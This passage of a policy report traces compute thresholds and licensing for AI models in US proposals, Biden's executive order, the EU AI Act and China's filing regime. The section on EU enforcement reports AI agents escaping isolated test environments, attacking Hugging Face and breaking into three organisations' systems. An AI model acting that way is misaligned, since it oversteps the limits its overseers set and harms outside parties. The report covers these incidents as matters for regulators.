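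Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to first set up a process for writing safety standards. Developers would also register with a regulator and report to it, so that officials could see what companies were building. Governments would then enforce the standards, either by punishing violations afterwards or by requiring companies to get a licence in advance. Reporting and licensing were separate proposals, so a government could adopt one without the other.

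A deployment licence would work much like drug approval. The developer would have to show that a model met the safety standards before releasing it widely. Anderljung and colleagues thought a development licence might be needed too, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies may use it internally for months. Its conditions could include security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They cited American rules that require a special certificate before anyone flies an experimental aircraft, and that require laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens to register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

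The result of a risk assessment would determine whether and how the developer could release a model. A model with no severe risks could be released without extra restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would monitor the released model closely for perhaps a year. A model with some dangerous uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. A model whose severe risks nobody could reliably control would not be released.

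Some companies used the word "licensing" for much less than this. In his written testimony, Altman referred to "licensing or registration requirements". Pistillo and colleagues quote a Microsoft policy paper from the same month that listed advance notice of large training runs as an example of a licensing requirement. A company that only has to give notice can go ahead without waiting for approval, so some corporate support for licensing was really support for reporting.

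### The arguments over licensing

Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. Few companies could afford the largest training runs, and a licensing requirement would give those already in the market an advantage. Altman answered that oversight should concentrate on those few companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GeekWire (2023). Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents and proposed subsidies to help smaller developers comply. A high threshold also exempts small companies, but a challenger would have to apply for its first licence just as it became a serious rival, when an incumbent would already have staff and experience to handle the process.

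Open models posed a separate problem for licensing, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download and modify. Graham and Altman both wanted an agency that could revoke licences, but revoking a licence would not remove copies already on thousands of private computers. Advocates of open release feared that licensing would amount to a ban, since no developer can vouch for every later modification. Supporters of licensing argued that an open release should be checked beforehand because it cannot be reversed. Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, told Congress that the government should be able to stop the free sharing of sufficiently capable models.

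As a partial solution, Anderljung and colleagues proposed calling a model's ability dangerous only if access to the model made harm significantly more likely than it would be without access. Under this test, an open model that added nothing to what people could already do would not count as dangerous. But a regulator would need a reliable way to measure the difference, and none existed in 2023.

Senators also doubted that any agency could do the job. Mazie Hirono said she couldn't imagine a scheme able to regulate something so vast. Montgomery wanted existing agencies to act at once, but Senator Chris Coons replied that they lacked both money and legal powers. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, suggested requiring developers to make a case for a model's safety to outside scientists, as drug companies do. Officials would then have less to find out for themselves, though somebody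 would still have to decide what level of safety was sufficient. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that there was no robust set of tests for dangerous abilities and that the industry might capture a regulator with too little expertise.

Supporters of licensing gave Congress good reasons to wait. Altman told Hirono that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems and that current models didn't need it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licences for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified, and they called their own definition of a frontier model too imprecise for a statute.

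### Where the licensing proposals stopped

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a short framework for a federal AI law that went further than the witnesses had. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The licensing requirement therefore covered GPT-4, which was already on the market and which Altman had said needed no licence. Licensees would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents, and the body could audit them. The framework also proposed letting people harmed by AI sue. The senators did not turn the licensing scheme into a bill before that Congress ended in January 2025.

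In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) proposed a framework confined to extreme risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to notify the government of their plans, evaluate the models and obtain a licence before release. The senators left open whether an existing department, a committee of several or a new agency would issue the licences. They and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill in December 2024 to create a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney, its lead sponsor, retired.

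The other proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, was a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. It would have required developers of smaller models to register and run standard tests, and developers of models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more to submit a safety plan and wait for a permit before training or release. No member of Congress introduced it.

OpenAI's support had faded by then as well. Fortune (2025) called Altman's May 2025 Senate testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023. He urged senators to keep doing what had worked for so long and avoid a silly mistake. This shift fits the evidence from offshore oil leasing, where commercial groups acted on self-interest more than ideological groups did, and it suggests that the 2023 licensing coalition was less solid than it looked.

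### Executive Order 14110

The White House acted faster than Congress. In July 2023 it obtained voluntary promises on safety and security from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and on October 30 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but one part bound companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Opponents objected that Congress had written the act to secure supplies during the Korean War, not to govern software in peacetime.

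Companies had to report to the Commerce Department on what the order called dual-use foundation models, meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The reports covered:

- current and planned training of such models;
- protection of the training process and the weights against theft and sabotage;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

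*General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order required companies to report tests but not to conduct any. A developer that had run no tests had nothing to report and could still comply. A company could also report an alarming result and release the model the next day. The reporting duty was therefore weaker than a requirement to evaluate models, and weaker still than a licensing requirement.

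Until Commerce wrote a better definition, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as viral genomes. They also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

The order does not explain these figures, but the public record suggests where the first one came from. Matheny told a Senate subcommittee in April 2023 that companies should report training runs above 10^27, and Jeff Alstott, also of RAND, suggested 10^26 in Senate testimony later that year. According to Pistillo and colleagues, estimates put GPT-4 at about 2.1 x 10^25, so 10^26 was nearly five times as much, and no known model had reached it. The threshold therefore covered roughly the next generation of models, and no company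 had to report on an existing model when the order took effect.

The cluster line follows from the general threshold by simple arithmetic. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster just large enough to report would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A cluster would need about 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, to reach the cluster threshold. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third of the maximum speed, so a reportable run on such a cluster would take about five weeks. The threshold therefore let the government identify companies that had the equipment for a reportable training run, whether or not they had announced one.

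The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because specialised models need much less computation, and the same cluster would reach it in 17 minutes. It applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could escape it by mixing in enough ordinary text. Pistillo and colleagues cite researchers who calculated that a model trained with less than 10^26 operations could include all known protein sequences in its training data and still avoid the duty to report. Inspectors may also find it technically difficult to check how much of a model's training data was biological.

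### Two proposed rules and one final one

The order told Commerce to collect reports, and in January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun. A permanent system needed a regulation, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that controls exports, proposed on September 11, 2024. Companies that passed the thresholds, or planned to within six months, would report every quarter. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It had not issued a final version when Biden left office.

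A second proposal, from January 2024, would have made American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. It too was still a proposal a year later.

The bureau did finish a third rule, which it issued in the last week of Biden's term. The rule mainly rationed exports of AI chips, but it also required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt, as were many transfers by companies from the United States and close allies. The rule relied on export control law, which already allowed the government to require its approval before an export. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

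President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later, he signed a new order requiring agencies to review everything done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could demand the same reports again without asking Congress.

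### Did a one-party order damage the cause?

Some advocates of AI safety blame their own side for this outcome. Anton Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that the policy window that opened with ChatGPT was too small for campaigners' ambitions, and that they failed to protect their gains from partisan attack. Rules about future dangers impose paperwork immediately, but their benefits come later and are hard to see. Leicht thinks campaigners should instead have built institutions that could earn trust before the next opportunity.

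A few months after the revocation, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that Republicans associated safety policy closely enough with Democrats to retaliate against it, but Democrats did not care about it enough to defend it. Leicht added that the public tells pollsters it supports safety rules but does not rank them among its priorities. Others in the movement say that advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties before backing any measure, and that the order achieved too little to be worth the resentment, since companies could report a risk and carry on.

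The record partly supports this criticism. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. The US AI Safety Institute, a testing body set up in the Commerce Department after the order, outlasted the reporting duty because the Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is only one case, but it is the kind of result to expect if Leicht is right.

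It is less clear that a better route existed. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework and the Romney bill each had sponsors from both parties, and neither came to a vote. Republican suspicion of regulation predated the order. In the December 2021 survey of state legislators, Republicans were already much less willing than Democrats to expand the government's capacity to deal with AI. The order also instructed more than fifty federal agencies on subjects that included civil rights and immigration. The platform attacked the whole order for hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas, so the reporting duty may have suffered mainly because of what else the order contained. A separate order limited to national security would have shown more clearly whether Republicans objected to compute reporting in particular.

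The 10^26 figure also outlasted the order. California legislators put it into a bill in February 2024, and it is now in three state laws, so advocates of a statutory threshold eventually got one from states, though not from the federal government.

### Why reporting fitted the window and licensing did not

Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits the autumn of 2023 well. ChatGPT's release had convinced officials that there was a problem, specialists had proposals ready, and the administration wanted to act. But all of this was as true of licensing as of reporting. The theory can explain why reporting passed and licensing stalled only through its conditions for a proposal's survival, especially technical feasibility. Commerce could start collecting reports with a threshold and a list of questions, whereas even advocates of licensing said that nobody had a standard for refusing a license.

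Feasibility also depended on who could adopt a measure. The Defense Production Act let the president demand information, but no statute gave the president a general power to forbid the release of a model within the United States. The president could therefore require reporting, the weaker measure, by executive order, while licensing had to pass both chambers of Congress, which Durbin had described as built for delay. Baumgartner and Jones's emphasis on venues explains this difference better than Kingdon's three streams do.

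Kingdon's theory explains less of what came next. The reporting rule was as feasible in 2024 as it had been in 2023, yet it never became final. Commerce took more than ten months to propose it, which left four months to finish it before the change of president. A policy window may stay open long enough to issue an executive order but close before an agency can complete the regulation meant to make the order last.

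The coalition prediction, that a threshold passes only when a former opponent gains something, is hard to test here because there were few opponents to win over. The threshold passed without a shock that put new officials in charge and without a concession to any opponent, which seems to count against the prediction. But OpenAI and Microsoft had both suggested some kind of compute threshold in May 2023, and organised opposition came mostly after the order.

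The export rule conflicts more clearly with punctuated equilibrium, or at least with its strict prediction that licensing advances only after a focusing event and a change of venue. The bureau already controlled chip exports, and no disaster prompted it to add a licence for model weights. The rule is weak evidence because it was narrow and nobody ever had to obey it. But it showed that officials could find a licensing power for AI models in a law written for other purposes, as they did again in June 2026.

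## European Union, 2021 to 2026: a compute threshold enters the AI Act

Negotiators in Brussels agreed to add a compute threshold to the AI Act less than six weeks after Biden's executive order. The bill predated ChatGPT and originally contained no rules for models.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The proposal applied to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and sorted them by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set heavy requirements for "high-risk" ones in fields like recruitment and law enforcement. Chatbots and some other products only had to be identified as AI, and the rest faced no new requirements. The high-risk rules followed the EU's system for products such as toys and lifts, in which manufacturers check a product against legal requirements before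 selling it and national inspectors monitor the market afterwards.

### Why a law about uses acquired rules for models

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that ChatGPT upset two assumptions behind this design. The Commission had assumed that each AI system has a particular purpose. But an employer can ask ChatGPT to rank job applicants or to write a birthday poem, so no single intended use determines its risk. The Commission had also assumed that companies develop and sell whole systems, but OpenAI's GPT models could run other companies' products as well as ChatGPT.

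Lawmakers could have kept the old design and left responsibility with the company selling the product, since a model does nothing until somebody builds it into one. Meyers and colleagues describe a dispute that made this unattractive. Companies building products argued that they couldn't answer for flaws in a model somebody else had trained, while model developers refused responsibility for risks that appeared only in other companies' products. Lawmakers also came to think that some risks came from the model itself, whatever its use.

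The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon to react to it. Its text extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes, and left the details to the Commission. The Parliament had not yet voted, so it was the first institution able to write rules with ChatGPT in mind.

The European Parliament adopted its amendments on June 14, 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the result as the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. Developers of "foundation models", the large models on which others build products, would have had to identify risks early, test for safety and cybersecurity, and document their work. The Parliament set no size threshold, so a small firm's foundation model would have faced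 the same requirements as GPT-4.

### The bargain of December 2023

In November 2023, while the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the Act in closed talks called trilogues, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and developers to govern themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Gstrein and colleagues also list Spain, which was chairing the Council at the time, among the governments that challenged the Parliament's position.

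The governments had companies to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha were Europe's best-known hopes of competing with OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, publicly warned that the Act could kill the company.

The negotiators reached a deal on December 8 after what Gstrein and colleagues call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon. The deal created two tiers of obligations for "providers", the Act's word for developers that put a model on the market. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must do much more, and the Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

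Both sides could call this a success, because the Parliament got binding duties on models and the three governments got a compute threshold that no European developer was known to have crossed. GPT-4's training compute was estimated at about twice the threshold. The governments also got a weaker version of the codes of conduct they had wanted, since a company could use an approved code to demonstrate compliance with the law. The Parliament approved the final text on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, and the Act entered into force on August 1.

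### What happens when a model crosses the line

Until the provider shows otherwise, the law presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The process starts with the provider, which under *Article 52* of the AI Act must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Providers usually learn this before they meet the condition. For example, a company planning the 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP run described earlier would know before training began. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that the two-week period should start when the company commits resources to the run.

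With its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier. Meyers and colleagues note that adding a model to the tier is easier than removing one, which suggests that lawmakers worried more about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a harmless one.

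The Commission can also designate a model that no provider has notified, or one below 10^25 FLOP whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. A provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier.

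The Act tells the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary. This doesn't require a new statute, because the Commission can use a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers granted by the legislature. The Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within a few months but cannot rewrite it. The AI Act's threshold is therefore easier to change than those in the American state laws, if the Commission wants to change it.

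The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added two compute thresholds. Training compute above 10^23 FLOP is an indication that a model able to produce text, images or video is general-purpose. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

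Meyers and colleagues point to a gap in the Act's reporting rules. If a model outside the upper tier contributes to a fatal accident, the Act does not require its provider to report it. Unless the product that uses the model is itself high-risk, the only company that may have to tell the authorities is the one that sold the product.

### The Code of Practice and outside testing

Once a model is in the upper tier, its provider must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the provider to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act thus requires testing, whereas Biden's order required companies only to report the tests they had chosen to run. But Article 55 allows the provider to do the testing itself.

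Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in consultation with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warnings about AI risk, chaired one of the drafting groups. The Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025, two months after the Act's deadline for a code and three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the upper tier.

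Companies that follow the safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. A company may skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. While few qualified evaluators exist, companies could use the second exception so often that the requirement has little effect.

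The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, complaining that the Code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

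ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that the AI Act requires outside testing of very capable models. That is accurate for companies that signed the safety chapter, subject to its exceptions. A company that had not signed and relied on its own testers could argue that the statute requires nothing more, and no court has yet decided the question.

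### Why the Omnibus left the model rules alone

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026, when most of the high-risk rules were also due to start.

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause both the high-risk rules and the model rules for two years. On November 19, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed the high-risk rules and gave generative AI products already on the market more time to label their output, but left the model rules on schedule. The Parliament adopted it on June 16, 2026, and the Council on June 29. It entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on July 27, six days before the high-risk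 rules would have applied.

The stated reasons for delay concerned the high-risk rules. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* cites the late appointment of national authorities and missing harmonised standards, without which manufacturers had no agreed way to check their products. Neither problem delayed the model rules, because the Commission's AI Office enforces them itself and the Code of Practice already offered companies a way to comply. The model duties had also been in force for more than three months when the Commission made its proposal, so a pause would have suspended existing obligations, whereas the high-risk duties did not yet apply.

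Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* confirms that the delay to the high-risk rules did not change the enforcement powers over models. Critics of the Act got less than they wanted. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels only gave itself more time.

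### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas the largest penalty in Illinois is $3 million per violation. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters on September 11 that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over particular incidents.

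By then the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so the earlier date probably comes from the letters themselves. In one set of requests, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. A company that answers such a request with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

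Incidents during testing are harder cases. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to ECO, more than 700 agents, or copies of the models acting on their own, were involved. Anthropic then reported three incidents. A testing partner had misconfigured an exercise and left Claude with real internet access. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the model broke into the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords.

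In the autumn, the Commission asked the two companies how many of these incidents had occurred, whether they had any effects in the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said that companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The companies' replies arrived on November 24.

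The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and a provider could argue that a test gone wrong is research. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt. The Commission would cite Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. At the time of that report, the Commission had sent only information requests and had fined nobody under the model rules.

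The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Pour Demain, a think tank that favours strong enforcement, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to check providers' claims, including those about compute.

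### Is compute a good trigger?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the standard defence of compute thresholds in 2024. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they propose using compute as a first filter. They expect compute to indicate risk because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better, a pattern described by scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or they pursue the wrong goals. They argue that officials should examine a model more closely once it crosses the threshold, and that other evidence should then determine which precautions the company has to take.

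Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models have repeatedly outperformed larger ones, and a fixed threshold cannot keep up with such changes. Hooker prefers thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

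DeepSeek V3, released by a Chinese developer in December 2024, shows what Hooker has in mind. It uses about 37 billion parameters on each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 x (3.7 x 10^10) x (1.48 x 10^13) ≈ 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold, yet the model competed with others that were probably above it. Meyers and colleagues attribute much of DeepSeek's success to distillation, in which a large model "teaches" a smaller one. The smaller model's training compute excludes the compute its developer or a competitor used to train the teacher. They also warn that companies and officials will focus on calculating or gaming the compute figure instead of asking whether a model is dangerous, and they want the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft gave support or input to their project, though the criticism closely resembles Hooker's.

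Changes in how companies build and run models have also weakened the link. Erben and colleagues describe models that use more computation to reason at length before answering, which improves the results without adding to training compute. Developers also train models on text generated by other models, and update them so often that it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. To catch false declarations, an official could compare an estimate based on the model's size with one based on the chips used and the hours they ran.

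They still conclude that compute is the best proxy available before release, and they recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, with regular reviews of the number. Heim is one of the four contributors, and the recommendation is close to Hooker's moving threshold, so the two camps disagree less about the future of compute thresholds than their papers' titles suggest.

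The AI Act fits neither camp especially well. Heim and Koessler treat crossing the line as a reason to investigate, but under the Act it triggers all the upper-tier duties at once, unless the provider wins its exceptional rebuttal. A false alarm can thus place a heavy burden on the provider, while a risky model that falls below the line escapes those duties unless the Commission notices and designates it.

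### Pressure to move the line

The threshold covered one or two models in 2023. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Bengio also backed a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were within months of crossing the threshold, and the Commission had still not committed to changing it. A European Commission fact page described the threshold as under review in May 2026. The amended Act still contained the old figure in November.

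If the aim is to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the compute threshold is already too low or soon will be. But if it were raised, providers of models that were among the strongest two years ago would no longer have to report incidents, even though those models don't become harmless when better ones appear. Any new threshold would also soon be too low.

### Governments, companies or the calendar

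Ronit Justo-Hanani's *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union* (2022) tests three explanations for the beginnings of the EU's AI policy: global economic competition, the structure of the EU's institutions, and the preferences of domestic actors such as governments and firms. She found that all three shaped the reform, at different stages. Her study predates the fight over models, but the threshold allows a more specific test of these explanations. By late 2023, governments, companies and the legislative timetable were each pushing toward a somewhat different result.

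The influence of national governments explains the form of the rule better than its existence. France, Germany and Italy wanted no binding duties for models in the Act, but won only a narrow upper tier and a role for codes of practice. This also fits the prediction that a threshold passes only when a former opponent gains something, since these governments gained an exemption for European companies. The exemption didn't last, because a fixed threshold also covers European developers as their models grow.

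Company influence is visible mainly through those governments, and its limits are clearest in 2025. Mistral and some of Europe's largest industrial companies were among the firms that signed a letter that year asking for a two-year pause. The firms obtained delays of 12 to 16 months on the high-risk rules and none on the model rules. The biggest American developers were also divided, since Google and OpenAI signed the Code but Meta refused. Meta publishes its model weights and so has different commercial interests from Google and OpenAI, which makes the split weaker evidence against the business-power theory than it first appears.

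The timetable explains more of the outcome. When ChatGPT appeared, the Council had nearly finished its text and the Parliament had not, so the Parliament, the institution friendliest to regulation, wrote the model rules. The June 2024 parliamentary elections put pressure on everyone to settle in December 2023 or risk leaving the bill to a new Parliament. A compute threshold, which companies could check for themselves, was easier to agree on overnight than a definition of dangerous capabilities. Two years later, the model duties survived the Omnibus partly because they had started first.

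The 10^25 threshold stayed where a 36-hour negotiation had set it, even though France and Germany asked for a higher one in 2025, companies would have welcomed the change, and the Commission could have started it on its own. The legislative calendar helps explain why the threshold did not change, but not why it was set at that level or why lawmakers wanted model rules in the first place.

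## China, South Korea and the United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026

Most theories of policy change assume something like the situation in Washington and Brussels, where rival groups could each appeal to an institution able to slow the others down. China's ruling party allows no organised opposition. South Korea's legislators passed their AI law almost unanimously. In Britain, a government with a large majority has still not introduced the bill it promised in 2024.

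### China: a filing that works like a licence

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency that polices online content, set up a registry of algorithms in March 2022. It first covered recommendation programs, such as those that pick a user's next video. Article 24 of the rules, reprinted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could spread opinions or help people organise. Providers of these services had to file a description of the algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days after launch.

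For generative AI, the CAC reversed that order. It published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final Interim Measures took effect on August 15. They require the same kinds of service to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but do not create a licence by name. The CAC added a separate filing for the generative model itself and required companies to complete it before launch. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public on August 31, 2023, after officials cleared it.

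A company launching a public chatbot today goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out which procedure applies. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains that a company needs a full filing if it developed, fine-tuned or hosts the model itself. An application that directly uses somebody else's filed model needs only a lighter registration.
2. It talks informally to the CAC's provincial office. No rule requires this, but Tech Jack Solutions, which sells compliance advice, describes it as universal practice.
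3. It tests the model against a technical standard and writes a security assessment.
4. It submits the filing to the provincial office, which reviews it and passes it to the national CAC. Provincial offices handle the lighter registrations alone.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list. The provider must then display the model's name and filing number prominently, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* notes.

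The technical standard makes the third step demanding. A committee of standards experts issued it in early 2024, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it. The company must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 98 percent of them acceptable. The company must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 of those questions must pass.

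Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals, one with questions the model should decline and the other with questions it should answer. If the company draws 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

European regulators would recognize some of the 31 risks, such as discrimination, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. Others concern what a model may tell users about China's political system and history. The list mostly covers what a chatbot says and how its provider treats people, so a model could pass every test on it and still help an attacker break into a power company's network.

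Chinese law calls the procedure a filing rather than a permit, but a company cannot offer a public service until officials accept its paperwork. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially those with many users or illegal content, and that app stores must check compliance before listing a product. These rules meet this report's definition of licensing. ChinaTalk's interviewees repeatedly described the procedures as poorly formalised and constantly changing, which gives officials wide discretion.

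The CAC had a standard for refusing a licence, which American supporters of licensing lacked. Chinese officials had censored online content for decades and could set pass marks for it. They did not try to measure whether a model was dangerous in the sense the American proposals meant. The Chinese rule applies only to public services, so a company can train a model of any size, or use one internally, without this approval. The rule resembles the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, but it uses a different test and does not include their development licence.

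The CAC had accepted 302 generative AI service filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. By June 30, 2026, AppInChina's figures show 988 filings and 598 registrations. Accepted filings rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to about 38 a month over the next year and a half. These figures exclude rejected and abandoned applications, so the increase does not establish that approval became easier.

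China's rules on labelling AI-generated content began to apply in September 2025, and in November a national standard with broadly similar tests replaced the 2024 document. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, added a general clause on AI risk monitoring and safety oversight, which may lead to more regulation, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Chambers adds that companion chatbots must undergo a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as a million registered users. The CAC has kept adding duties based on a service's audience and function, and it has not adopted a compute threshold.

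### South Korea: a threshold set by decree

South Korea took longer to legislate. An AI bill cleared a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Members of the next Assembly introduced 19 bills, which a committee merged into one, and on December 26, 2024, 260 of the 264 members present voted for it. The vote was a rare agreement between the parties during a constitutional crisis. The Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol twelve days earlier for declaring martial law.

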